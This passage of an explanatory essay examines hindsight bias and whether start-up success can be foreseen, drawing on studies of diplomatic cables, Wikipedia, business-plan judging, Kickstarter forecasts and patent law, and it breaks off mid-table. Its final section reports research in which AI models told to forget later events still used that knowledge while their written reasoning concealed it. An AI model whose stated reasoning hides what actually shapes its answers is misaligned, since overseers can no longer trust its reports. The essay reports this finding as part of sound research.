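"The meeting at which Google began" is a narrative sentence. A Chronicler at Stanford could have recorded that Larry Page met Sergey Brin, what they talked about and what each thought of the other. The phrase is true, but nobody could have used it until Google existed. "Excite turned down Google" also describes an event in terms of what came later. Excite turned down a student research project, and a reader who hears the decision described that way is much less likely to wonder how anyone could have been so blind.

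*What did Danto show?* gives two reasons why people may be unable to describe an event in a certain way until later. Sometimes the later event hasn't happened yet, as when the Thirty Years War began in 1618 and nobody could know it would last thirty years. At other times people lack the concept they would need. Charles Darwin spent hours examining the rocks in a Welsh valley in 1831 without noticing the signs that a glacier had shaped it, although he later thought them as plain as the remains of a burnt house. Both reasons can apply to companies. Nobody in 1995 could have described Amazon's bookshop as the start of a cloud-computing business, because that business was years away and hardly anyone had the idea of one.

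The paper accepts Danto's examples but denies that they matter much in practice, since everyone already knows that some questions can't be answered until later. It also denies that they make history special. When a population splits, for instance, biologists can't tell whether a new species is forming, and have to wait many generations to find out.

Danto's argument explains why it is so hard to retell a company's early history fairly, since the usual names for the events already imply how the company turned out. But it doesn't show that success is unpredictable. The Chronicler can't record that a great company has begun, but could still give the two students a one in a thousand chance of starting one, and that estimate could be good or bad.

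### Two million diplomatic cables

Computer scientists and historians tested how often people can recognise an important event while it is happening, using almost two million cables that American diplomats sent and received between 1973 and 1979. They combined 22 labels on the cables, including ones for urgency, secrecy and the seniority of the intended readers, into a score for how important each cable had seemed at the time. Decades later, government historians chose 1,723 of the cables, or 0.09%, for the official record of American foreign policy.

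The diplomats' labels did contain information. Of the ten cables with the highest scores, eight concerned major events such as the Iranian Revolution and the civil war in El Salvador. When the researchers mixed historic and ordinary cables in equal numbers, the score separated them well, but it did steadily worse as they added more ordinary cables. In the full collection, the highest-scoring cables were only about four percentage points more likely than the lowest-scoring ones to end up in the official record. The sample of 19 winners and 19 failures has the same problem, because a sign that works well in a balanced sample can be a poor guide when winners are rare.

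The researchers also trained a machine-learning model on the text and labels of the cables from 1973 to 1978, then tested it on those from 1979. Historians had chosen 168 of that year's roughly 322,000 cables.

| Method | Cables picked as historic | Correct picks | Historic cables missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score from the diplomats' labels | 770 | 17 (2.2%) | 151 |
| Model trained on earlier years | 200 | 27 (13.5%) | 141 |

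A random pick would be right about once in 1,900 tries, so both methods did far better than chance. They were still wrong about most of their picks and missed most of the historic cables.

This may understate the model's precision. Of its 173 wrong picks, 83 were about the same subjects as cables that the historians did choose, and historians don't include every cable about a negotiation. If those 83 count as correct, precision rises to 55%. The model's misses are harder to excuse. One of the lowest-scoring cables in the official record was part of a review of the State Department's policy against hiring gay people. It looked like routine administration, and it became important because of what later happened to gay rights.

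The test is somewhat unfair to the diplomats, who were never asked to predict what historians would care about. An urgent, secret message about a meeting with a foreign leader needs attention today even if everyone forgets it by next year. The researchers also chose the weight of each label themselves. The 2.2% therefore measures how well labels for urgency and secrecy predict historical importance, and diplomats who tried to forecast that importance might have done better.

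### Histories written after the event

Most people know the early days of Google or Amazon only from what others have written. Researchers can test whether hindsight gets into such accounts by comparing versions of a Wikipedia article from before and after an event, since Wikipedia saves every version of every article.

Von der Beck (2018), in *I knew it all along*, describes how she, Aileen Oeberst and others compared Wikipedia articles from before and after various events. They found no sign of hindsight bias for most kinds of event, but they did find it for disasters. Eight weeks after the Fukushima nuclear disaster of 2011, the article on the power plant strongly suggested that an accident had been coming, unlike the version from just before the disaster. The difference came mainly from facts that people already knew before the disaster but only added to the article afterwards, such as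 the risks of that type of reactor. Editors could add such facts without breaking Wikipedia's rules on neutrality and sources.

To find out whether the bias comes from the writers, von der Beck and her colleagues gave 176 people eleven short, invented newspaper reports about a dam in Spain. Some also learned that the dam had collapsed. Everyone then wrote an article following Wikipedia's guidelines, alone or with others. Three raters scored from 1 to 5 how strongly each article suggested that a disaster was likely, inevitable and foreseeable. Articles by people who knew about the collapse averaged 2.49, and the others averaged 1.92. Writing with others made no difference. The more likely and inevitable the writers thought the collapse had been, the higher their articles scored.

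These articles can also influence readers. In another experiment, 135 people read about a Russian hydroelectric power station. Those who learned of an accident there and also read the biased Wikipedia article thought the accident more inevitable than those who only learned of it (d = 0.62). The differences in how likely and how foreseeable it seemed could have been due to chance. The article also gave its readers more facts, so some of the increase in perceived inevitability may have been reasonable.

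The Fukushima article allowed a cleaner comparison because people around the world already knew about the disaster. Von der Beck had 446 people in six countries read either the version from before the disaster or the later one. Readers of the later version rated the disaster 1.2 points more likely on an 11-point scale and slightly more foreseeable, but no more inevitable. In a smaller follow-up, the later version affected American readers but not Vietnamese ones. Biased articles do seem to increase hindsight bias modestly, but the part of the bias they increase differs between studies.

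In *Wikipedia outperforms individuals when it comes to hindsight bias*, Oeberst, von der Beck and colleagues (2019) followed a state election and found hindsight bias in people's judgements but not in the Wikipedia article about it. In *What Determines Hindsight Bias in Written Work?*, Meuer, Nestler and Oeberst (2023) used one field study and three experiments to examine when written accounts become biased.

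None of these studies tested company histories, but a company's success is more like an election victory than a nuclear disaster, so a Wikipedia article about Google may be fairly free of the bias. Founders' memoirs and business books are more likely to have it, because their authors set out to explain a success and no rule requires them to be neutral. Even if everything in such a book is accurate, it can make the success seem more foreseeable than it was by leaving out facts that pointed to a different outcome.

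A writer can see clear early signs of success even before the outcome is known. Days after Malaysia Airlines flight MH370 disappeared in March 2014, von der Beck asked people what they thought had happened to it. A year later the aircraft was still missing, but opinion had moved towards a technical failure. People whom she asked to recall their original estimates remembered giving this explanation a 41% chance on average, when they had given it 21%. Believing that they knew the answer was enough to change what they remembered. In the same way, a writer who believed in November 1999 that the online grocer Webvan had already won could have found plenty of early signs of its success.

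## How well do judgements made at the start predict which companies succeed?

To measure foresight fairly, a researcher has to record the judgements first, wait for the results, and count the failures along with the successes. This is hard with start-ups because the judgement can affect the result. Investors help the companies they pick, and a founder who hears a harsh verdict may give up. A few studies have mostly avoided this problem, and their results range from no detectable foresight to a good deal of it, depending on what the judges saw and what they had to predict.

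### Summaries and business plans

The Massachusetts Institute of Technology runs a free service that pairs aspiring founders with experienced entrepreneurs and executives. Staff write a short summary of each new idea, with very little about the founders, and send it to all the mentors, who say whether they would like to work on it. Scott, Shu and Lubynsky (2015), in *Are “Better” Ideas More Likely to Succeed?*, treated these replies as judgements of 652 ventures that joined between 2005 and 2012. They counted as successes the 22.4% of ventures that had reached regular sales by the summer of 2014.

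Founders never learned how many mentors were interested, and each venture began with two to four mentors however popular it was, so the mentors' replies were unlikely to have influenced the results. Scott and colleagues mention earlier studies of Canadian inventions and Ghanaian businesses in which experts' ratings also predicted success, but those entrepreneurs saw their ratings and could act on them.

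The average idea attracted about six of 144 mentors. An idea that attracted about four more (one standard deviation) was 3.8 percentage points more likely to reach regular sales, or about 26% instead of 22%, after allowing for industry, patents and other facts known at the start. Having already formed a legal company was a stronger predictor. Ventures that had done so when they joined were about 32 percentage points more likely to succeed than similar ventures that hadn't, presumably because their founders were further along or more committed.

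The mentors did best in research-heavy fields (hardware, energy, life sciences and medical devices), where the same increase in interest went with a rise of about 5.6 points. For consumer products, consumer websites and business software, the rise was about 2.4 points, which could be due to chance. The published version of the study, *Entrepreneurial Uncertainty and Expert Evaluation* (2020), which covers 537 ventures and 251 judges, also concludes that experts could tell ventures apart in the research-heavy fields but not in the consumer and software ones.

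Scott and colleagues suggest that a venture built on a patent or a laboratory result must stay close to its original idea, whereas a website can become a different product within months. Someone who reads the first summary of a website may therefore be judging a product that never reaches the public. By this reasoning, Facebook would have been hard to judge. Google is harder to classify because it was a consumer website built on university research.

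The contrast between fields is uncertain because the gap between the two estimates in the 2015 figures is smaller than its margin of error. The mentors may have had a slight ability to judge software ventures too.

Experience in a venture's own industry didn't seem to help mentors predict its success. In the research-heavy fields, interest from mentors who had mainly worked in other industries predicted success, while interest from industry insiders did not. But about 110 outsiders judged each venture, compared with only 30 insiders, and averaging more opinions cancels out more of the individual errors. When the researchers redrew the groups to be nearly equal in size, the difference could easily have been due to chance.

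The mentors said only which ideas they wanted to work on, and regular sales are far easier to reach than a $500 million valuation. Among the ventures that went on to raise money from professional investors, the mentors' early interest no longer predicted which would reach regular sales, perhaps because the investors had already rejected most of the weak ones.

Judges in Nigeria read far more about each company but were worse at predicting success. In 2011 almost 24,000 people entered YouWiN!, the world's largest business plan competition. Twenty judges with local business experience scored the plans that got through the first round. The plans averaged 13,000 words plus financial projections, and each took 30 to 45 minutes to mark. *Predicting Entrepreneurial Success is Hard* (McKenzie and Sansone, 2019) compared the scores with the outcomes of about 2,100 of the firms three years later. It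 analysed the winners separately because they had received grants averaging almost $50,000, which helped them grow.

The scores had no reliable relationship with survival, sales or profits in either group. Among the winners, firms with higher scores employed slightly more people. But they had also received larger grants, and once McKenzie and Sansone allowed for this, the relationship could have been due to chance. The judges could also award marks for any promise that the other criteria missed, and these marks didn't predict success either. But one of the ten criteria, the owner's ability to manage, was related to all four measures of success among firms that received no grant.

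These firms had passed a first round that removed three-quarters of the applicants. It may be easier to spot a hopeless plan than to rank the reasonable ones. But some plans in the study still scored under 5 out of 100, and McKenzie and Sansone found no sign that the lowest-scoring firms did worse than the rest.

The judges didn't know the owners' age or sex, both of which were related to success. This doesn't explain the judges' poor results, because statistical models without those two facts still did better.

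### Facts that anyone could record

McKenzie and Sansone also tested models that used facts about the owners instead of the judges' scores. Economists had chosen a few facts for the simpler models, such as age, sex, industry and performance on reasoning tests. Three machine-learning methods could use any of 566 facts, including the owner's number of siblings. The researchers fitted each model to 80% of the firms and tested it on the other 20%. The table shows how often each method correctly predicted whether a firm without a grant would be operating three years later.

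| Method | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Predicting that every firm would survive | 58.8% |
| Judges' scores | No better than that |
| Two economists' models | 63.9% and 67.1% |
| One test of abstract reasoning | 67.1% |
| Three machine-learning methods | 60.2% to 66.2% |

A 12-question puzzle test predicted success as well as anything else did. But the owners took it in a follow-up survey after the competition, so this result doesn't come entirely from information collected at the start. McKenzie and Sansone assume that reasoning ability changes little in a year or two, which is probably right.

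Investors care more about finding the few firms that grow fastest. The tenth of firms that the judges scored highest included 13% to 16% of the firms that ended in the top tenth for employment or profits, compared with 10% for a random choice. For most of the models, the figure was around 20%, and the best model identified a third of the top employers. The top tenth of each test group contained only about 21 firms, so a model that identified 20% of them had picked about four, compared with about two expected by chance.

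Profits were so unequal that even this modest skill could be worth a lot. Among firms without grants, the judges' picks earned twice as much in total as a random selection, and the better models' picks earned three to four times as much. Among the grant winners, the judges' picks earned less than a random selection. The margins of error for all these figures overlap.

Simple facts are more useful for predicting success when the companies differ more to begin with. Registering a company in the United States puts a few facts on the public record, including its name, its legal form and the state whose law governs it. Guzman and Stern (2016), in *The State of American Entrepreneurship*, collected these facts for almost 28 million companies that registered in 32 states between 1988 and 2014. They added any patents and trademarks that a company held or applied for within a year of registering.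 They counted a company as successful if it sold shares to the public or was bought at a substantial price within six years of registering. Of the companies that registered up to 2008, 0.07% succeeded, or about one in 1,400.

Companies registered under Delaware law were 24 times as likely to succeed as the others. Those with an early patent were 90 times as likely, and those with a name of three words or fewer were three times as likely. Companies named after their founders were 70% less likely to succeed. These traits overlap, since founders who apply for patents often choose Delaware too. When Guzman and Stern considered the facts available at registration together, a Delaware registration multiplied the odds of success by 18.

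These facts can predict success without causing it. Outside investors often prefer companies governed by Delaware law, so a founder who plans to raise money has a reason to register there that someone opening a neighbourhood restaurant lacks. Guzman and Stern are therefore partly measuring founders' ambitions.

An earlier version of the study, which covered 15 states, ranked the companies by their estimated chance of success and found 69% of the successes in the top 5%. Even companies in the top 5% were unlikely to succeed, because success was extremely rare in that sample. Money and Banking's *Understanding Business Dynamism* gives the rate for the whole sample as one in 3,500. The table applies both figures to 3.5 million companies.

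| | Companies | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 5% | 175,000 | 690 | 1 in 254 |
| Everyone else | 3,325,000 | 310 | 1 in 10,726 |

A company in the top group was about 42 times as likely to succeed as one outside it, but fewer than 0.4% of the top group succeeded. At the 0.07% rate in the later version, about 1% of the top group would succeed.

The ranking also uses some hindsight. Guzman and Stern decided to count the words in a company's name after noticing that fast-growing companies tended to have short names. They also calculated the weight of each fact from companies whose outcomes they already knew, whereas a forecaster in 1998 would have had to guess those weights.

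The ranking would help an investor less than the 69% suggests, because restaurants and family firms rarely ask venture capitalists for money. Most companies that do ask probably already rank in the top few percent, and choosing among them is closer to what the Nigerian judges had to do. Two of the most famous companies also lacked one of the signs, incorporation in Delaware, when they started. Google first incorporated in California and Amazon in Washington, and both moved to Delaware later.

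### Thirty projects with the result still open

The mentors and the Nigerian judges weren't asked for explicit forecasts. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) asked people and language models to predict how much money 30 American technology projects would raise on Kickstarter, a website where the public pays towards new products. The people and models made their predictions between 31 October and 2 November 2025, while the projects were still raising money, and the researchers put the predictions in a public archive before the results were known. The models couldn't have learned the results in training, as they might when researchers test them on past companies with the names removed.

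The judges read a summary of about 500 words on each project's product, team and risks, which left out the project's name and the money raised so far. Each language model compared every pair of projects twice, once in each order, and picked the one it predicted would raise more. Each model's ranking was based on how many of these 870 comparisons each project won. Between them, 346 managers made the same comparisons, three each. Three investors with business-school training ranked all 30 projects on paper, without any software, while being filmed.

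The researchers scored each ranking by its rank correlation with the final result. This is 1 if the two orders are identical, around 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. To calculate it for n projects without ties, take the difference d between each project's predicted and actual place, square the differences, add them up, and use the formula

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

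Suppose five projects finish in the order A, B, C, D, E and a judge predicted B, A, C, E, D. Four projects are one place out, so the squared differences in rank add up to 4, and the rank correlation is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. The judge put eight of the ten pairs in the right order. Someone guessing at random would get about half the pairs right.

| Judge | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order | Share of the top five's money found |
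|---|---|---|---|
| Best language model (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 0.74 | 79% | More than 83% |
| Best of the three investors | 0.45 | 67% | 50% |
| Managers, combined | 0.19 | 56% | 85% |
| Worst of the three investors | 0.04 | 52% | Less than 50% |

(The last column adds up the money raised by a judge's five favourites and divides it by the money raised by the five most successful projects.)

With 30 projects, a rank correlation below about 0.31 could easily be due to chance, so the managers and the worst investor showed no reliable ability to rank the projects. The gap between the best model and the best person just misses the usual standard for statistical significance, and both were chosen after the results came in, the model from about 20 and the person from three. But the models' average correlation was about 0.51, so even a typical model did slightly better than the best investor.

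Csaszar and colleagues repeated the test on 26 more projects, using only models. The correlations were slightly lower, and the models that had done well the first time mostly did well again. Combining the best model's ranking with the best investor's gave a correlation of 0.67, lower than the model's ranking alone.

The managers may be better judges than they appear, because only one or two of them answered each comparison. A single hurried person's mistakes directly affected the ranking, whereas the MIT study combined the opinions of more than a hundred mentors on each idea. The models also had an advantage because one of them, a version of GPT-5, had written the summaries.

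In the last column, the managers' five favourites accounted for 85% of the money the top five raised, although their ranking was barely better than chance. The projects raised between $10 and $481,926, and the top five took about 88% of the total. The largest project raised about 41% of the top five's money, so a judge who left it out of her five favourites could find at most 59%. The difference between 85% and 50% may therefore be due to a single project. A venture fund's results can likewise depend on whether it owned one particular company.

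Money raised in a few weeks is a poor measure of long-run success. A Kickstarter project can raise half a million dollars and never deliver its product, or deliver it and close the following year. The public had also been paying for some time when the judges made their predictions, so the result was already partly settled.

The Kickstarter projects were mostly the kind of consumer ventures that the MIT mentors had trouble judging, yet the models ranked them well. This may be partly because a Kickstarter project can't change much in a few weeks, so the judges were assessing the same product that the public was paying for. Someone judging Amazon in 1995 had to allow for years of changes that Bezos himself hadn't planned. The Kickstarter results show that good judges can predict a lot from a short description when the outcome is only weeks away, but they don't measure how quickly that ability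 fades over longer periods.

### The same songs in eight worlds

Poor predictions don't prove that the outcome depended on chance, because better judges, or the same judges with better information, might have predicted it. To measure the role of chance directly, a researcher would have to start the same company many times and see how often it succeeded. Peter Thiel, an early Facebook investor, argues in *Zero to One* (2014) that statistics can't settle the argument over luck because every company starts only once.

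Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts used songs to start the same market several times. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), they recruited 14,341 people to a website with 48 songs by unknown bands. Visitors could listen to the songs, rate them and download them. Some visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands. The researchers assigned the others at random to one of eight "worlds", where they could also see how many earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every world began with the same songs and no downloads.

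The researchers measured each song's appeal by its downloads among visitors who couldn't see what others had chosen. In the eight worlds, popular songs became more popular and unpopular songs less so, and the winners differed from one world to another. Watts later gave the example of "Lockdown" by 52metro, which ranked 26th out of 48 among visitors who chose independently, but first in one world and 40th in another. When the researchers repeated the experiment with the songs listed in order of downloads, which made the early leaders easier to see, success became more unequal and less predictable.

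Quality still mattered, since the best songs rarely did very badly and the worst rarely did very well. But a song among the five most appealing had only about an even chance of finishing in a world's top five. Someone who knew exactly how good every song was would still have made many wrong predictions, because each song's rank depended partly on what the first few visitors happened to download.

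The comparison with companies works best where each customer makes the product more valuable to the next, which economists call a network effect. People joined Facebook because their friends were there, so a small early lead at one university could grow like a song's early downloads. If a few popular students at Harvard had preferred another site in February 2004, people might now be asking why nobody had seen that site's promise.

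The comparison is weaker for other companies. A person searching the web in 1999 gained little from other people using Google, and could try a rival in seconds. Google won its first users mainly by giving better answers. It gained from its size later, because advertisers want to reach many people and more searches help engineers improve the results. Amazon's size helped it negotiate with suppliers and build warehouses, but these advantages of scale don't depend on customers copying each other.

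Even a company with strong network effects can lose an early lead, as Friendster did, partly because its pages loaded slowly. Unlike the songs in the experiment, a company can fix its faults when it falls behind, and a competent rival can take advantage if it doesn't. The songs were also free, and the visitors, who were mostly young, had little reason to think hard about their choice. So although the experiment shows that a market can turn small accidents into large differences, we can't infer from it how much of any company's success came about this way.

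### Are start-ups lottery tickets?

In a chapter of his book titled "You Are Not a Lottery Ticket", Thiel argues that success is not mostly luck. His main evidence is that people such as Steve Jobs, Jack Dorsey and Elon Musk each started or built more than one company worth billions of dollars. If success were mostly luck, he argues, hardly anyone would have done this. He also thinks believing in luck is harmful, because founders who expect chance to decide their future have little reason to plan it, and investors who think they are buying lottery tickets stop looking closely at each company and prepare themselves to lose.

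A few founders would win repeatedly even if luck decided everything. If the roughly 850 winners among the 45,000 start-ups described earlier all tried again, each with the same 1.9% chance, about 16 would win a second time. On average, fewer than one would win a third time, so Thiel is right that luck at fixed odds can't easily explain three such companies from one person. But the odds don't stay fixed, because a founder who has already made investors rich finds it much easier to raise more money, and Musk also put much of what he made from PayPal into SpaceX and Tesla. Thiel also chose his examples after they had succeeded, and as a founder and investor he has a stake in the answer.

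A fairer test follows all founders who try again, as Gompers, Kovner and colleagues did for venture-backed founders in *Performance Persistence in Entrepreneurship* (2010). They counted a company as a success if it went public. Founders who had succeeded before had about a 30% chance of succeeding again, compared with roughly 20% for first-time founders and for those who had failed before. These rates are far above 1.9% because the study covers only venture-backed companies, many from the stock market boom of the 1990s, and counts public companies of any size.

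The success rate rose from 20% to 30% among founders who had succeeded before. That is a large advantage for an investor who backs many companies, but it is much closer to what we would expect if success were pure luck, with no difference at all, than if it depended only on lasting personal skill, with previous winners succeeding nearly every time. Founders who had failed before did hardly better than beginners, so having run a company was apparently not enough.

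Part of the advantage of previously successful founders came from timing. Of the venture-backed computer companies founded in 1983, 52% eventually went public, compared with 18% of those founded in 1985. Gompers and colleagues found that founders who had started one company in a good industry and year were more likely to do so again, which suggests that timing is partly a skill. They also point out that suppliers, customers and investors prefer to deal with someone who has succeeded before. A founder whose first success was pure luck would benefit from this preference too, so some of the gap between 20% and 30% may reflect reputation.

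Ben West, a software entrepreneur, argues instead that a start-up's success depends heavily on things its founders don't control, above all whether their industry grows. Uber needed people to own smartphones, and Google needed the internet boom. He rejects as false the idea that some founders have a magic touch, and cites the work of Gompers and colleagues as proof that even researchers who believe in skill find only a modest effect.

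West recommends comparing a company with its reference class. He thinks founders whose industries took off are much more likely to end up with billion-dollar companies than frugal founders are. He also thinks Bezos succeeded with Amazon because he noticed how fast internet use was growing and chose a business to match, though people often credit his frugality, such as the desks made from doors.

This question is useful for studying frugality, but nobody can use the second reference class when a company is founded, because founders don't yet know whether their industry will take off. Bezos could see in 1994 that internet use was growing quickly, but not that online shopping would become one of the largest businesses in the world. A fair reference class would be all founders who entered a fast-growing market at that stage, including those who sold groceries and pet food online and went bankrupt.

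West's example also partly supports Thiel. If Bezos deliberately looked for a growing market and found one, that was good judgement, even though he didn't cause the growth. West accepts that choosing an industry is one of a founder's most important skills, so he and Thiel mostly disagree about which skills matter and how much they raise the odds of success.

West also argues that founders must depend on luck, because investors insist on paying them mainly in shares, which could become worthless. But investors would have a good reason to do this even if skill decided everything, because a founder who owns shares gains by working hard and loses by wasting the investors' money.

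Whether a company's success was foreseeable is a separate question from whether it came from the founder's skill, but both men tend to treat whatever nobody could foresee as luck, or whatever a founder achieved as foreseeable. A founder may succeed largely because she handles a crisis brilliantly in her fourth year, using skill that an investor who met her in the first year may have had no way to detect. Conversely, an investor can sometimes predict success that has little to do with the founder, for example when a company holds the only licence for a valuable drug. Studies of early forecasts measure how much judges could see at the start, so a weak result could reflect luck, skill that was not yet visible, or both.

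Some early judgements can therefore be informative even when most of the outcome remains uncertain. If 100 of 1,000 start-ups each have a 10% chance of success and the other 900 each have a 1% chance, on average 10 of the first group and nine of the second will succeed, which gives the base rate of 1.9%. If a judge could perfectly identify the 100 promising companies, her picks would succeed ten times as often as the companies she rejected. On average, 90 of her picks would still fail, she would miss nine of the 19 successes, and she would not know at the start which of her picks would become the next Google.

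## Can someone who knows the ending set it aside?

When Fischhoff told students to answer as if they hadn't heard an ending, they still rated its probability about nine percentage points too high. Investors reviewing old decisions and writers describing Google's first year are also trying to set aside an outcome they know. Psychologists have looked for methods that work better than just trying to ignore it. More recently, researchers have asked language models to judge past events, hoping that a model could disregard outcomes in its training data or would fail to recognise a disguised case.

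### Explaining how it could have gone otherwise

The remedy with the best record is to explain how a different outcome could have happened. Roese and Vohs call this "consider-the-opposite" and describe a test by Arkes and colleagues (1988). Physicians read a patient's symptoms and several possible diagnoses, such as alcohol withdrawal, brain injury and Alzheimer's disease, then learned which was correct. Some also had to give a reason each diagnosis might have been true. They showed less hindsight bias than the others, but still showed some.

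Slovic and Fischhoff (1977) found that the method also works for scientific results. In one of their cases, researchers treat a hurricane with a chemical, and the hurricane either strengthens or weakens. Someone who has just read that it weakened may find this natural until she has to explain how the chemical could have strengthened it.

The method probably works because people tend to stop looking once they have one good explanation. Someone who has to explain how Google could have failed will remember that its founders first tried to license the technology, that it had almost no revenue in 1999 and that Yahoo was already popular. She already knew these facts, but had no reason to think of them once she had an explanation for Google's success.

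Asking people to imagine too many alternative outcomes can increase hindsight bias. Roese and Vohs cite experiments by Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002), among others, in which people had to think of either two or ten ways that events could have turned out differently. Those asked for ten showed more hindsight bias. Finding ten is hard, and people seem to take the difficulty as a sign that no other outcome was plausible. When people had to explain the real outcome instead, being asked for ten reasons made it seem less foreseeable than being asked for two. Both effects disappeared when the experimenters encouraged people to blame the difficulty on something irrelevant, such as the lighting in the room. Roese and Vohs therefore recommend considering no more than two or three alternatives.

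Imagining a different outcome can also strengthen the bias if it explains the real one too neatly. "If she had trained harder, she would have won the match" makes the defeat seem inevitable given how little she trained. "Friendster would have beaten Facebook if its pages had loaded faster" could have the same effect.

Outside an experiment, people can't tell whether they have corrected enough for knowing the outcome. Arkes could compare his physicians with others who had not been told the diagnosis. Someone who lowers her estimate of Google's early chances from 30% to 10% has no such group to compare herself with, and the right figure might be 2% or 15%.

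Experience in the field may not help either. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham's meta-analysis found less hindsight bias among experts, but Guilbault and colleagues, using more studies and a stricter definition of expertise, found no relation between expertise and the bias. A veteran investor may know more than an outsider about the companies of 1999 and still overestimate how clear their prospects were at the time.

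### Inventions that seem obvious once someone explains them

American patent law requires examiners, judges and jurors to set an ending aside. They already know the invention when they decide whether it would have been obvious, before the application, to a person with ordinary skill in the field. If it would have been, the inventor cannot patent it.

In *Patently Non-Obvious* (2006), the legal scholar Gregory Mandel reported the first experimental evidence of hindsight bias in deciding whether an invention was obvious. He gave mock jurors cases about fictitious inventions, telling some the inventor's solution and others only the problem. Jurors who knew only the problem were "substantially more likely to judge a solution non-obvious" (quoted in 271 Blog, 2006). The bias was larger than researchers had found in other legal judgements.

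Mandel tested jury instructions that named hindsight bias and told jurors to avoid it, but the jurors judged the inventions much as before. He also gave jurors evidence that lawyers call secondary considerations, which can include other people's failed attempts to solve the same problem, but this didn't remove the bias either.

271 Blog's *Should Obviousness in Patent Cases be Bifurcated to Avoid Hindsight Bias?* (2006) describes a warning that significantly reduced mock jurors' bias in another kind of commercial case. The defence lawyer told them that the other side wanted them to be "Monday morning quarterbacks", people who criticise a football team's decisions the day after the game. The same approach failed in a case about obviousness. Perhaps jurors find it easier to forgive a decision that turned out badly than to imagine not thinking of a solution they have just read about.

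In *Patently Non-Obvious II*, Mandel tested how people decide under the rules courts were already using. 271 Blog reported in November 2006 that he had come to favour splitting the trial, so that jurors could decide whether a solution was obvious before they learned what it was. According to the blog's summary, this produces "far more accurate" decisions. There is no independent measure of obviousness, so "accurate" presumably means close to the decisions of people who don't know the invention. Jurors in a split trial don't know it when they decide, so they have no knowledge to suppress.

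Real courts have not always behaved like Mandel's jurors. The law article *Not So Obvious After All* describes the years before a 2007 Supreme Court ruling, when "to the Federal Circuit, almost nothing was obvious". The Federal Circuit, which hears most American patent appeals, had restricted the grounds for calling an invention obvious. Such rules can outweigh hindsight bias on average, but they don't help a judge tell which inventions were obvious. Similarly, an investor who halved every estimate she made in hindsight of a company's chances would be no better at telling which companies had been predictable.

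Mandel later studied real decisions by the patent office and the courts in *A Nonobvious Comparison* (2016). He reports that similarly placed decision-makers disagreed strikingly often about whether inventions were obvious. He found only tentative evidence that people with technical training show slightly less hindsight bias.

These results apply most directly to the remark that "anyone could have thought of that", which is a different claim from saying that a company's success was predictable. Larry Page, Jon Kleinberg and Robin Li all thought of ranking web pages by their links, so the idea was evidently within reach of skilled people in the 1990s. But someone who knew this would still have had to guess which of them, if any, would build a great company on it.

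### Writing the prediction down first

Many scientists now preregister their studies, which means they record their predictions and analysis plans before they see the results. They do this partly to guard against hindsight bias. Rubin's *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias* quotes an influential 2018 article in which Nosek and colleagues argue that this bias makes it hard for researchers to distinguish real predictions from explanations they thought of afterwards.

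In *Does preregistration protect against hindsight bias?*, Blank, Kieslich and colleagues (2026) describe what they call the first empirical test of this question. They asked 351 researchers who were presenting posters at conferences how expected their results had been. If preregistration protects against the bias, researchers who had preregistered should have called their results less expected. But Rubin reports a correlation of −.01 between preregistration and expectedness, which is practically zero. Blank and his colleagues were surprised, and concluded that psychologists have probably overestimated how general hindsight bias is.

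The result is hard to interpret because the presenters chose whether to preregister. Researchers may be more willing to register a prediction when they are fairly sure of it. Preregistered results would then have been more expected from the start, which could hide a protective effect of preregistration.

The project's web page, *Preregistration and hindsight bias*, describes preregistration as "unrelated to hindsight bias", but the survey measured only how expected the results seemed afterwards. To measure hindsight bias, the researchers would also have needed to know how likely each presenter thought the result was before seeing it.

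The study could also have missed a useful effect if few presenters had preregistered. With 351 people, a correlation of −.01 has a 95% confidence interval of about −.12 to .10. If half the presenters had preregistered, that interval would rule out a reduction in expectedness larger than about d = 0.23. If only a tenth had, the reduction could be as large as d = 0.39, which is the average size of hindsight bias in Guilbault and colleagues' meta-analysis.

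Even if writing a forecast down does nothing to change how the outcome feels later, the record can still correct a distorted memory.

### Telling a language model to forget

Almost everyone who could assess a search engine today knows what happened to Google, so researchers are interested in using a language model as an outcome-blind judge, one that assesses a company without information about what became of it. But a model is trained on a huge amount of text from before a date called its training cutoff, and that text describes how most earlier events turned out. A forecast of a past event has look-ahead bias if it uses information from after the forecast date.

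Researchers can avoid this by asking about events that haven't happened yet, as in the Kickstarter tournament, but then they have to wait for the results. Some have tried the quicker method of telling the model to use only what it could have known before a certain date.

*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether nine AI models could ignore what they had learned about events after a given date. The models answered 477 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus, and were told to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023, when none of the answers was known. The answers to 201 of the questions became known before any of the models' training cutoffs, so the models had probably seen them. The answers to the other 276 came after all the cutoffs. A model that fully obeyed the instruction should do about as well on the first group as on the second.

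They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), averaged over many forecasts. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives a 90% chance to an event that happens scores 0.01 for it, while one who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Without the instruction, the models did much better on the old questions. The instruction closed 48% of this gap overall, with 91% closed for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics. Li and colleagues suggest that models have more trouble suppressing knowledge of heavily covered events, such as elections.

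The 91% is therefore less encouraging for judgements about Google than it looks. Most business questions in a forecasting tournament are about events that few people remember a year later. Google's success is more like an election in this respect, because people have written about it for more than 20 years.

Once the models had the instruction, writing out their reasoning before answering made little difference. The researchers checked this reasoning for references to anything that happened after the date and found none in 98% to 99% of cases, yet the models still did better on the old questions. Models trained specifically to reason at length made slightly fewer such references than the others, but their remaining gap was larger, at 0.097 points on the Brier score compared with 0.067. A model's forecast may therefore be influenced by later events even when its reasoning doesn't mention them.

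One alternative explanation is that the new questions were harder. To check this, the researchers looked at questions settled in the last three months of 2024, after GPT-5.1's training cutoff but before DeepSeek-V3.2's.

| Questions | GPT-5.1's Brier score | DeepSeek-V3.2's Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Settled in October to December 2024 | 0.204 | 0.136 |
| Settled after both models' cutoffs | 0.21 | 0.23 |

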